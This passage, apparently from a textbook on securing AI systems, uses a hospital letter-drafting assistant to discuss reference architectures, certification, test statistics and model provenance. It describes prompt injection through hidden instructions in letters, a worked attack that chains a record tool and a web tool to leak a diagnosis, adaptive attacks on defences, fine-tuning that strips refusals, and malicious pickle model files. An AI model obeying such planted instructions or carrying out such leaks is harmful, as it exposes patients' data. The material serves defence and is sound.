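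FINOS's counts add up to 117 links between threats and controls, spread unevenly. Eight controls address the threat that a model will memorise sensitive data and later disclose it. Three threats have only one control each: the poisoning of an agent's memory, the compromise of agents that work together, and the theft of passwords and keys through an agent's tools. The number of links does not measure protection, since one strong control can protect better than eight weak ones. But a firm that relies on a single control has no other defence if it fails, so these three threats deserve early attention from anyone adopting the design.

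The catalogue's labels can also mislead. FINOS classes 15 controls as preventive and eight as detective, meaning that they are intended to notice a problem. One of the detective controls applies the access rules of source documents to searches, so that users cannot see content they have no right to see. Because that aim is preventive, a firm that relied on the label might build a control that only detects unauthorised access when it needed one that blocks it.

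FINOS leaves important decisions to adopters. The objective of its acceptance testing control lists accuracy, robustness, bias and other criteria but sets no pass mark. Adopters also choose their own products for each layer.

The catalogue is still a development build, credits a "Development Team" as author and names no outside reviewer. In August 2026, FINOS (2026) listed the library as a Labs project, the stage before incubation, and said the group behind it planned to eventually publish its work on a FINOS-hosted site for machine-readable designs. The same month, FINOS's *From AI Principles to Executable Governance* (2026) announced that the community would begin to explore a conformance programme. Until one exists, a firm that claims to follow the framework has no FINOS assessment to support the claim.

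### Designs from cloud suppliers

Cloud companies publish architectures built from their own services. Amazon Web Services (AWS) issued its security reference architecture for AI in February 2026 and lists its own Security Customer Outcomes Team as the contributors (AWS, 2026). The contributors therefore know the products well, but they also work for the company that sells them.

AWS sets the scope of security by use case, with one matrix for generative AI and another for how much autonomy an agent has. Customers can choose a service that AWS manages or build their own. AWS has also released templates for two common arrangements, sending requests to a model and letting a model draw on a collection of documents. AWS says the templates help developers get started with separate network zones, identity management, encryption, detection of prompt injection, and logging. For agents, AWS's *Providing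 secure access, usage, and implementation of generative AI autonomous agents* lists the services to place in a dedicated account, including those that store conversations with users.

Microsoft offers several designs for a chat application. It describes the basic version as suitable for learning and trials, and warns against using it in production. In the baseline version, according to Microsoft, the parts of the application reach the company's cloud services only over private connections, and everything an agent sends out passes through a firewall. Another version is for organisations with a shared cloud platform, where a central team runs the network and each application team runs its own part.

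The baseline would give a hospital much of what it needs at the boundary with the model supplier. The hospital would still have to decide which outside addresses the firewall should let through. The baseline also can't specify for the record gateway which patient a clerk has confirmed, or for the mail service which specialist may approve a letter, because those rules depend on how the hospital works. Microsoft presents the sample code for its baseline as a foundation for custom solutions.

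FINOS organises its catalogue around threats and doesn't tie it to one supplier, whereas AWS and Microsoft say which services to switch on and how to connect them. A bank could build from a supplier's design and then check it against the 32 FINOS threats to see which ones it doesn't address.

### Australia's duty to evaluate existing designs

Australia has made such a comparison compulsory for its government agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released the Australian Government's AI technical standard on 31 July 2025. Under *Statement 2* of the standard, agencies "must" evaluate existing reference architectures. They also have to consider reusing pretrained models, and whether to build in-house or use off-the-shelf software or services. The system has to fit the government's digital direction and work consistently with other agencies' systems.

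The Digital Transformation Agency marks this criterion as required but only recommends the previous three, which concern how an agency organises the work and where it hosts the system. It also recommends that agencies watch for new architectures and use them to update their systems.

An agency must evaluate the existing designs, but it can still build its own. The criterion does not specify how thorough the evaluation must be, so a short memo that dismisses every published design might pass. A more useful evaluation would examine each boundary separately. If the hospital group compared its needs with the FINOS architecture this way, it could adopt the controls on model versions, document access and agents' permissions. It would discard the threats that concern trading strategies and checks on bank customers. The architecture does not cover matching a letter to a patient, so the group would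 have to write that control itself.

An agency's responsibilities under the standard depend partly on who built the system. Dundas Lawyers, an Australian law firm, explains that some of the standard's statements apply only conditionally when a provider built the part in question. If an agency uses a model without training it further or connecting it to the agency's own information, the provider will carry out parts of the standard. The agency may then need an agreement with the provider, or rigorous testing and monitoring of its own.

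The Digital Transformation Agency has since added guidance on agents. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the addendum offers best practice and that the standard's existing requirements still apply, so a team planning an agent must evaluate existing architectures too.

### Adopting a design and departing from it

An organisation can save work by approving a design once and letting its teams reuse it. FINOS's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes how banks do this with CALM, a language for writing an architecture as a file that software can read. Once a development team gets a pattern approved, systems that follow it take much less time to approve. FINOS, which develops CALM, wrote the document as a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial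 system, and gives no figures for the time saved.

A CALM pattern lists the parts a system must have and the constraints on them, and a tool uses it to generate the outline of a new design. In the hospital group, the pattern would require a record gateway between the assistant and the database. A hospital design that connected the two directly would fail a check against the pattern. FINOS's project page describes running such checks each time programmers build a new version of the software, before it goes live. Strict versioning also records which pattern the organisation approved and when, so an auditor can see which rules applied to a system.

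FINOS also wants human approval built into the running software, because a rule in a policy document is easy to bypass. Its loan-approval demonstration sends an application to a human reviewer if an agent reports high risk or low confidence, and approves low-risk applications automatically. The hospital group could use the same kind of software but would have to remove automatic approval, because its architecture requires a specialist to approve every letter.

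Some hospitals will be unable to follow the pattern in full. If they have no official way to depart from it, they will probably do so quietly. A written deviation keeps the difference visible. Suppose that one of the six hospitals has old records software that cannot limit access to a single patient:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule not met | The assistant can read only the confirmed patient's record |
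| Reason | The records software grants access to all patients or none |
| Temporary control | The assistant reads a nightly copy that holds only patients with an open referral |
| Remaining risk | The assistant could read the record of another patient in that copy |
| Owner | Head of clinical systems |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, when the hospital replaces the software |
| If the date passes | The assistant loses access to records, and clerks look them up by hand |

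The owner is a person with the authority to fix the problem or switch the assistant off. The expiry date forces a new decision. Without that date, the hospital could postpone its new software for years while the temporary copy became permanent. The last entry makes the expiry date more than a reminder by attaching a consequence to it. The entry also follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, because access is reduced if nobody acts.

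The hospital should record the deviation in the same file as the design, so that the automatic check accepts it until the end of March and fails the build afterwards. If the deviation weren't recorded there, the check would raise an alarm at every build, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The central team should also review the deviations from all six hospitals together. If four hospitals need the same one, the fault is probably in the architecture.

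A build-time check examines files, so it misses changes that an administrator makes directly to a live system. At a FINOS conference in Toronto, Rizzo and Beltramini (2026), engineers from the software company Mirantis and the security firm ControlPlane, proposed a deployable version of the multi-agent architecture that uses drift control to catch such changes. Software compares the running system with its stored description and corrects or reports any difference. Their session demonstrated how to build such a system but did not measure how well it withstands attack.

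### How a sound diagram can fail

Even if the hospital's diagram is right in every detail, one setting could leave the system open to attack. For example, Microsoft's baseline design relies on keeping traffic inside a private network, but Microsoft warned that the new version of the web portal where engineers set up the service did not fully support this isolation from end to end. Engineers who needed it had to use the older portal or other tools. Someone who followed the diagram in the new portal could therefore have ended up with less isolation than the diagram showed.

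The login method is another setting that a diagram may not show. Microsoft allows programs to connect with an API key, which is a long password that is simple to set up, or with accounts that have specific roles. Keys give less precise control than roles over what each user may do. Both methods look like the same arrow between two boxes, so the architecture has to specify which one to use, and anyone checking a deployment has to look at the actual setting.

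An unlisted connection is another kind of failure. Suppose a programmer notices that some letters arrive in Polish and links the intake service to a free translation website. The change takes an hour and helps the clerks, but it sends patients' letters to a company with which the hospital has no contract, across a boundary that nobody has examined. FINOS told the Financial Stability Board that deployed systems often diverge from approved designs, and that the risk grows when AI agents write the code. A check of the design file would miss the link if the programmer never added it. A firewall that blocks every unlisted address would stop it, provided the intake service's traffic also passes through that firewall. The hospital can look for other unlisted links by comparing its network records with the diagram.

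The threat model can also go out of date while the diagram and settings stay correct. After a year, the hospital might let the assistant keep notes on how each specialist likes replies worded. The notes are stored inside the assistant, so the diagram gains no new arrow. But text from one letter could now enter the notes and affect replies about other patients. FINOS lists this threat as memory poisoning, but the hospital's table has no row for it because the assistant had no memory when the team wrote the table.

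Staff can change the risk without changing the software. For example, specialists might start using the drafts to decide which patients to see first, even though the hospital tested the assistant only for writing replies. FINOS also lists this kind of drift as a threat. An automatic check would miss it, because the system would still match the approved version. To catch such changes, the hospital has to name the events that reopen the threat model, such as a new data source, a new tool, added memory or a new use, and assign someone to watch for them.

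## What validating a component establishes

The hospital group's architecture relies on the record gateway to refuse every record except the confirmed patient's. Suppose the group buys the gateway from a supplier instead of writing its own. It could look for four kinds of evidence that the gateway works:

| Evidence | Who examines the gateway | What they examine | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
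| Supplier's claim | The supplier | Whatever it chooses | The wording of the claim, which may name no version or settings |
| Independent test | Testers from outside the supplier | One copy with particular settings | The attempts the testers made on that copy |
| Certificate | An approved laboratory, and an authority that reviews its report | The product and its documents, against a published standard | The standard's requirements, for the stated version and configuration |
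| Mathematical proof | Engineers, using software that checks each step | A formal description of the code and of the requirement | Every possible input, provided the proof's assumptions hold |

A supplier's claim is more useful when it is written into a contract, because the buyer can then seek compensation if it proves false. An independent test is worth more if the report lists what the testers tried, since they could have found no way in after an afternoon of testing or after six weeks. A certificate helps a buyer compare products, but the standard may have little to do with the buyer's problem. A hospital's gateway could be certified for its encryption and still send the wrong patient's record.

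Only a proof covers every input, and proofs are rare because they take so much work. In 2009, a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Among other things, the team assumed that the processor worked correctly, so the proof gives no protection against processor flaws such as Meltdown. Researchers disclosed that flaw in 2018, and it let programs read protected memory on many Intel processors.

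Researchers can also prove some narrow properties of AI models, for example that changing each pixel of a particular photograph by less than 1% will never alter a vision model's answer. Such a proof covers only that photograph and that kind of change. Nobody has formally defined "an instruction hidden in a letter", so nobody can prove that a language model will ignore every such instruction. Proving properties of the ordinary programs around a model is more practical.

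### How a cryptographic module gets its certificate

FIPS 140-3 is a US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles the keys. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme together. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they rely on encryption to protect sensitive but unclassified information.

According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, the requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which covers 11 areas and sets four levels of security in each. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, prescribes the test methods, so that different laboratories should reach the same verdict. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* (2025) describes the route to a certificate:

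1. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory and gives it the module and its documents.
2. The laboratory tests the module against each requirement. The module's encryption algorithms and its source of random numbers go through their own validations. If the laboratory finds a fault, the vendor must correct it and submit the module again.
3. The laboratory sends its report to the programme and pays a fee, and the report waits for a reviewer.
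4. Reviewers from the two governments read the report and send comments. The laboratory replies, with more tests if necessary, until the reviewers have no further objections.
5. The laboratory and the reviewers check the final details.
6. The authorities issue a certificate number and publish an entry in a public database, with the module's version number and the configuration that the laboratory tested.

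The reviewers judge the laboratory's report and do not normally repeat its tests, so the result depends heavily on the laboratory. The vendor chooses and pays that laboratory, which could tempt it to be lenient. To counter this, NIST requires each laboratory to have at least two testers who have passed an exam, which they must retake every four years. After its first year, a laboratory must also submit at least two reports a year so that reviewers can monitor its work. Laboratories receive penalty points for bad reports, including five if a reviewer discovers a security flaw in the module or a deliberate misrepresentation. If a laboratory receives 12 points within two years, the programme recommends suspending its accreditation.

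The entry for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shows how specific the result is. OpenSSL (2025) announced in March that version 3.1.2 had been validated. The certificate covers the library's "FIPS Provider", the part that contains the approved functions. NIST's *Certificate #4985* (2025) gives it an overall level of 1, the lowest, and an expiry date of 10 March 2030. Physical security doesn't apply, because the module is software.

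The certificate carries a caveat that it covers the module only in "approved mode" and gives no assurance of the minimum strength of the keys the module generates. A key is only as hard to guess as the random numbers used to make it, and a software module may get those numbers from the computer it runs on. A hospital could use the validated module with a poor source of randomness and get keys that an attacker can guess, even though the certificate is accurate.

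The tested configurations can be narrow. NIST's *Certificate #4282*, which OpenSSL obtained under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, includes among its tested configurations the Debian 11.5 operating system on a Dell Inspiron 7591 with an Intel i7 processor, listed once with the processor's encryption acceleration and once without. Certificates also expire. NIST planned to move FIPS 140-2 modules to a historical list after 21 September 2026, and agencies could then use them only in existing systems. NIST's *Certificate #4811*, another OpenSSL entry, is now on that list.

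Validating a specific version takes time. The sec-certs project's *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security component records 377 days in the government queue after laboratory testing. The report waited 329 days for a review to begin, and the review and comments took the other 48. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules. Vendors keep releasing new versions during the wait. By October 2025, seven months after the certificate for version 3.1.2, OpenSSL (2025) had submitted version 3.5.4 for validation. Even a security patch produces an unvalidated version, according to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016).

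Validation can still miss a serious flaw. In 2017, researchers reported that a library from the chip maker Infineon generated some encryption keys so weak that an attacker could work out the private key from the public one. Devices with that library had passed validation under two long-established schemes, FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria.

### Common Criteria and ETSI's assessment guide

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating IT products, from smart cards to firewalls. The supplier writes a security target, a document that lists the product's security functions, the threats it should counter and the conditions it needs. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national authority issues the certificate. Governments and user groups also publish protection profiles, which are ready-made requirements for one type of product. Many certificates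 state an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A higher level does not mean the product has more protections.

Buyers need to read a certificate's conditions as well as its level. In 2002, Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate against a profile that assumed a well-managed group of users with no hostile intent. A company that connected it to the internet did not meet that assumption. Such mismatches are less likely under FIPS 140-3 because the standard sets the requirements, not the vendor. One standard can set them only because all cryptographic modules do similar work.

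ETSI names TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)*, as the companion to its AI baseline. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that this guide was still in development, which left assessors without an agreed list of the evidence needed for each provision.

Writing that list will be easy for the provision on hashes. The provision on withstanding adversarial attacks is vaguer, so the guide would have to state which attacks the assessor should try, how many attempts are enough and what failure rate is acceptable. If it left those choices to each assessor, two systems might get the same verdict after very different tests.

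ETSI has published another specification, TS 104 008, for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. ETSI (2026) argued in its announcement that point-in-time audits are no longer enough for such systems, and proposed automated assessment that continues while the system runs. This could reveal a change much sooner than a yearly audit, but it leaves open which tests to automate.

### Why a model is harder to validate

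Even a cryptographic module has too many possible inputs to test them all, but a laboratory can learn a great deal from a sample, because the standard specifies the correct output for each input to an encryption algorithm, and short, readable code handles every input in the same few steps. If the code encrypts a varied set of messages correctly and a reviewer finds no special cases in it, it will probably encrypt other messages correctly too.

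Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of just 100 pieces, and most have no single correct answer for a tester to check the output against. The tester also can't tell from the weights which inputs the model will treat alike, so a good reply to one prompt is weak evidence that the model will reply well to a slightly reworded version.

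The outputs also vary. Developers usually let a model choose at random among several likely next words, which makes its text less repetitive. Suppose a certain letter misleads the hospital's model in one run out of 20. A tester who tries that letter once has a 95% chance of seeing a harmless draft and recording a pass. Testers can switch off the random choice, but the hospital may not use that setting.

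The model's behaviour also depends on what its users add:

- **Prompts.** A hospital might add "follow the referring doctor's requests where possible" to the standing instructions to get more helpful replies. That sentence could make the model more likely to obey an instruction that an attacker has planted in a letter.
- **Tools.** Each added tool widens what a misled model can do, as in the shop's refund system.
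- **Fine-tuning.** In 2023, researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further on ten harmful examples. The model lost much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

A certificate for the model alone would therefore describe a configuration that hardly anyone uses. Certifying the model together with one hospital's instructions and tools would be more relevant to that hospital but of little use to the other five.

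### How much a run of clean tests shows

Testers can't cover every input, but they can estimate how often a model fails. Suppose they give the hospital's model 300 letters with hidden instructions, and none of the drafts follows them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent tests are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

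(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*.

If a model passes all 300 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A model with that failure rate would fail on about 100 of 10,000 letters, yet it would pass all 300 tests about one time in 20. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000. If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The supplier can't restore the 1% bound by correcting that failure and repeating the same 300 letters, because the model has then been adjusted to fit the test.

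The calculation also depends on conditions that testers can easily break. If they write 30 letters and reword each one ten times, and the rewordings make no difference to the model, they have in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%. If all their test letters are in English, the bound does not apply to letters that arrive in Polish. Finally, the calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

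Even a perfect sample gives a failure rate only for similar letters in the same proportions, but an attacker chooses which letters to send. If the failure rate is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 different letters has a 63% chance that at least one will work, and with 300 letters the chance is 95%. The testers' 300 clean results therefore can't rule out a weakness that an attacker would probably find in 300 attempts. The attacker can then send the successful wording repeatedly, so the average failure rate no longer matters.

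A real attacker would usually do better than a fixed set of test attacks, by studying each reply and adjusting the next attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks of this kind to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The earlier figures could still have been accurate for the attacks in the original tests.

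For deliberate attacks, reporting effort is more informative than reporting a failure rate: how many skilled people searched, for how long, what they knew about the system and when they first succeeded. From this the hospital can learn whether a weakness took ten minutes or ten weeks to find. Unlike the 3/*n* bound, it gives no guarantee about the next attacker, who may have more time or a better idea.

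### Two secure parts can make an insecure system

Suppose the hospital gives its assistant two tools from different suppliers. The record reader fetches the confirmed patient's record and has no connection to the outside. The page reader opens web pages so the assistant can look up medical guidelines, but it has no access to records. Each supplier hires a tester, who correctly concludes that patient data cannot leave the hospital through that supplier's tool.

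Then a letter arrives with a hidden instruction to add the patient's diagnosis to the end of a web address on the attacker's site and open that page. The assistant gets the diagnosis from the record reader and passes the address to the page reader. The attacker's server logs the address, including the diagnosis.

Neither tool malfunctioned. The record reader was safe because the data could not leave the system, and the page reader was safe because it had no data to send. Connecting both to the same model gave that model the data and a way to send it out. Repeating either supplier's test would not reveal this problem, so the hospital has to test the combination.

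Such failures also happen without AI. Web browsers and servers used to compress some data before encrypting it. Compression is harmless by itself, and encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. In 2012, researchers demonstrated an attack called CRIME, which added guesses to a victim's web requests and measured the length of the encrypted result. A correct guess repeated text already in the request, so the request compressed to a shorter length. They could then recover the secret that kept a user logged in, without breaking the encryption.

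AI systems combine components in many new ways. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) includes communication between agents and shared memory among the places where risks emerge when AI systems work together. Test methods have concentrated on individual components. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) deals with AI components. According to *certification and evaluation*, a list of standards from the Cypriot research centre KIOS, testers also need to examine how components work together, but the ETSI report does not cover that.

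### Certificates for AI products in 2026

Several certificates for AI already exist, though they mostly concern how an organisation works. Auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. They check, among other things, whether a company assigns responsibilities and assesses risks. A certified company may be more careful than an uncertified one, but the auditors do not measure how often its model obeys hidden instructions.

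HITRUST, a US organisation best known for certifying the protection of health data, has offered a certificate for the security of deployed AI systems since late 2024. This certificate is closer to what the hospital group needs, because it covers a particular system and an outside assessor checks the controls. However, the assessor checks whether the controls are in place, so a hospital would need separate evidence of how well they resist a determined attacker.

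Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of most listed high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, will assess their own conformity. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices. A declaration of conformity for a recruitment tool will therefore usually be the supplier's own claim, though the supplier faces legal penalties if it is false.

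AI suppliers can also advertise FIPS or Common Criteria certificates for the ordinary parts of their products. "FIPS-validated encryption" is useful evidence of how a chatbot protects stored conversations, but not of what it will reveal when asked. Under FIPS 140-3, a cryptographic module undergoes standard tests, and each tested version has a public entry. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor HITRUST's certificate provides an equivalent for a model.

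### What a useful record would contain

Until such a scheme exists, a buyer can ask the supplier for a record that makes the limits of its tests visible. An invented record for the hospital's letter-drafting model might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Component | Release 4.2, in the compressed version that customers receive, with the hash of the weights file |
| Configuration | The attached standing instructions; random word choice on; supplier's input filter on; no tools |
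| Requirement | No draft follows an instruction hidden in a letter |
| Testers | Independent laboratory, paid by the supplier; customers may see the raw results |
| Sample tests | 3,000 different letters in English, one run each; no failures; upper bound 0.1% for letters of this kind |
| Search for failures | Two specialists who knew the standing instructions, 40 hours each; first success after six hours; three successful letters attached |
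| Conditions | Software limits the model to one patient's record; a specialist approves every draft; nothing opens web addresses from a draft |
| Not tested | Other languages, images, use with tools |
| End of validity | 1 November 2027, or any earlier change to the weights, instructions, filter or tools |

Suppliers should report the two sets of results together, because one that published only the sample tests could truthfully advertise 3,000 letters without a failure. The search showed that a specialist can mislead the model within a working day, so the hospital should not rely on the model's resistance to protect patient data. It should check that its own gateway and mail service meet the listed conditions, and test the complete system with the three letters that misled the model.

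The record would also show when the evidence no longer applies. If the hospital added the page reader, its deployment would no longer match two entries, because the laboratory tested the model without tools and on the condition that nothing opens web addresses from a draft.

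## Checking where models, data and software came from

The test record for the hospital group's letter-drafting model covers release 4.2 and gives the hash of its weights file. Suppose the group decides to run that release on its own servers, and an engineer downloads the files from a model hub, a website where developers share models. The record is useful to the hospital only if these are the files the laboratory tested. Someone could have altered them on the supplier's computers, on the hub or on the way to the hospital. To check for this, the engineer needs the model's provenance, the verifiable record of where a model, dataset or program came from and how its makers produced it.

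### Hashing the files

A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even a single weight. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a value usually written as 64 letters and digits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same value. If the engineer hashes the downloaded weights and gets the value in the test record, she can be confident that she has the file the laboratory tested.

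But a released model usually consists of several files. The weights may fill a dozen, alongside a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes. An attacker could leave the weights alone and replace the tokenizer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers all the files as one unit, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing software writes a manifest, which lists every file with its hash, and then signs the manifest.

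The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends this format. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains that signing each file separately would force users to collect and check every signature, and the files could get out of sync. With a manifest, a computer can hash many files at once. If a hub offers the same model in several file formats, users can also check only the files they need.

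Hashing takes time because the computer must read every byte. At one gigabyte per second, a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to repeat the hashing at every stage of a model's life, and proposes using the graphics processors that run the model. It also uses a Merkle tree, in which the software cuts the model into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. If a developer changes one block out of 1,024, the software needs to rehash only that block and the ten values above it. The tree saves little time when further training changes weights in every block.

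### Signing the manifest and checking the signature

Hashes alone wouldn't protect the hospital from an attacker who controls the hub, because the attacker could replace both the model and the list of hashes. A digital signature would let the hospital detect the replacement. The supplier keeps a private key secret and publishes a linked public key. Signing software uses the private key to calculate a signature from the manifest. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the manifest, but nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the private key.

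A private key that stays in use for years is worth stealing, since the thief can sign malicious models with it. The OpenSSF format accepts such keys, but it also works with Sigstore, an open-source signing service that uses a new key for each signature. The process, based on the flow in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, would look like this for release 4.2:

1. When training ends, the supplier's training software logs in to an identity service, which confirms which person or program is asking to sign.
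2. The software creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity and expires shortly afterwards.
3. The software hashes the model's files, signs the manifest and throws away the private key.
4. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can quietly remove an entry.
5. The supplier uploads the model to the hub with the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry. The hub can check them on arrival.
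6. The hospital's engineer tells the verification software which identity she expects. The software checks the certificate, the log entry and the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The log entry shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid, so the hospital can still verify the model years later. The supplier can also use the log to discover that a rogue employee has signed a model in the company's name, if someone there monitors it.

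CoSAI advises producers to sign models as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter a model before it is published. Users should likewise verify them as close as possible to the moment of use. If the hospital checks the files only when it downloads them, it won't notice if an intruder replaces one on its server a week later. Its software should therefore repeat the check each time it loads the model.

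Checking who signed a model matters as much as checking that the signature is valid, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under his own name. If the engineer copies the expected identity from the download page, an attacker who controls that page can substitute his own. She should take it from somewhere else, such as the contract with the supplier.

Signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model, as CoSAI claims, but only for users who verify signatures and refuse unsigned files. A distributor could also send a hospital that asked for release 4.2 the older release 3.9, which has a valid signature but a known weakness. The hospital can prevent this by listing the exact hashes it accepts.

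Adoption of model signing is uneven. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Google tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its hub for models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this prototype, in which the hub signs each model during upload with the identity of the uploader's account. Model authors don't have to learn anything new, but the signature doesn't show what happened to the model before the upload or whether the uploader trained it. Signing is less common elsewhere. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites earlier research which found that provenance records on Hugging Face, the main hub for downloadable models, were often incomplete and rarely signed.

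Checking a signature also requires the hospital to have the files. If it used the model on the supplier's servers, it would have nothing to hash. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore protects stored model files but not a running model's outputs. Evidence about what a remote computer is running has to come from that computer's hardware.

### Model files that run code

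Opening some model files runs a program. Many models are saved in pickle, a file format from the programming language Python. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, such as "create a table of this size" and "fill it with these numbers". An instruction can also call any function that the file names, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands and use it to copy the hospital's passwords to another computer.

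The command runs while the server loads the file, before anyone has sent the model a letter. The model can work normally afterwards, so testing its answers would not show that the command had run.

Weight-only formats prevent a model file from running code when it is loaded. A file in Safetensors, the best-known of these formats, begins with a list of the tables it contains and their sizes, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loading program only copies numbers into memory. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face has offered Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees PyTorch, one of the main programming libraries for AI.

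Safetensors protects only the weights file. Some models can be loaded only by running Python code that comes with them, and that code can do anything other programs can. The weights in a Safetensors file can also be poisoned, since weights alone can make a model behave harmfully.

In February 2024, researchers reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious code that ran on any machine that loaded them, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 100, because Protect AI's "suspicious" category includes files that use a risky function but may be harmless.

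In *PickleBall* (2025), Kellas, Christou and colleagues reported that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used the risky pickle format, and that scanners both miss malicious files and raise false alarms. The hospital can refuse all pickle files instead of relying on a scanner. CoSAI gives this as an example of a rule to apply even when the signature is valid. If a model exists only as a pickle file, an engineer can convert it to Safetensors on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or patient data.

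### Recording how a program was built

A signature identifies who signed a file, but a buyer may also want to know how the supplier made it. For the hospital's record gateway, that means knowing which source code the supplier used and which computer turned it into the finished program. An intruder on that computer could add a hidden way into the gateway, and the supplier would sign it without noticing.

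SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of guidelines that software makers can adopt in stages. Its build levels concern provenance, meaning a record of the source code, the build system and the steps that system followed.

| Build level | What the software maker needs | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record for each release | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code |
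| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the program after the build |
| 3 | A build service that isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of its reach | Interference during the build, including forged records |

The hospital could require level 3 for the gateway and configure its servers to reject any version without a matching record. This would stop a programmer at the supplier from building a special version on a laptop and sending it to the hospital, but it would not stop an attacker who gets harmful code into the official source, because the build service would still record and sign the result. SLSA has added a separate track for protecting source code.

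### What an AI bill of materials contains

A signed build record covers one component, while an AI bill of materials lists all the software, models and data in a system. Here is an invented entry for the hospital's model in CycloneDX, a common format for such lists, with the hash shortened.

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "letter-drafter",
  "version": "4.2",
  "hashes": [
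    { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9c1f...e07a" }
  ],
  "properties": [
    { "name": "trainingDataSource", "value": "Referral letters, version 7" },
    { "name": "quantisation", "value": "8-bit" }
  ]
}
```

If the supplier later discovers that version 7 of the letters contained poisoned text, each hospital can search its lists for the dataset's name and find the affected models. The search works only if the entries are accurate and everyone uses the same name for the dataset.

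Writing these lists by hand is slow, and they go out of date with every update. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues built a system that generates them automatically, which they describe in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026). The system is for trusted research environments, the closed systems where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. It lists the installed software before a job starts, notes what the job loads while it runs, and records the model's structure and file hashes. It then looks up each program in public databases of known vulnerabilities and ties the job's results to the list with a Merkle tree. The paper calls the programs that do this AI agents, but describes them as small Python processes that follow pre-defined logic.

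The main test used a model that predicts cancer outcomes. Radanliev and colleagues planned to compare three ways of recording its parts: by hand, with an ordinary software bill of materials and with their own system. They also ran tests on other workflows, with these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Software environments rebuilt from the records | 98.7% match with the original |
| Reported vulnerabilities that were correct | 96.2% |
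| Known vulnerabilities that the system found | 91.4% |
| Analyst's time for each check | 41 minutes, down from 110 |

The system would miss about nine of every 100 known vulnerabilities, mostly because programs used unlisted parts or because version names were ambiguous. The 98.7% figure applies to rebuilding the software around a model, not to reproducing the model itself by repeating its training.

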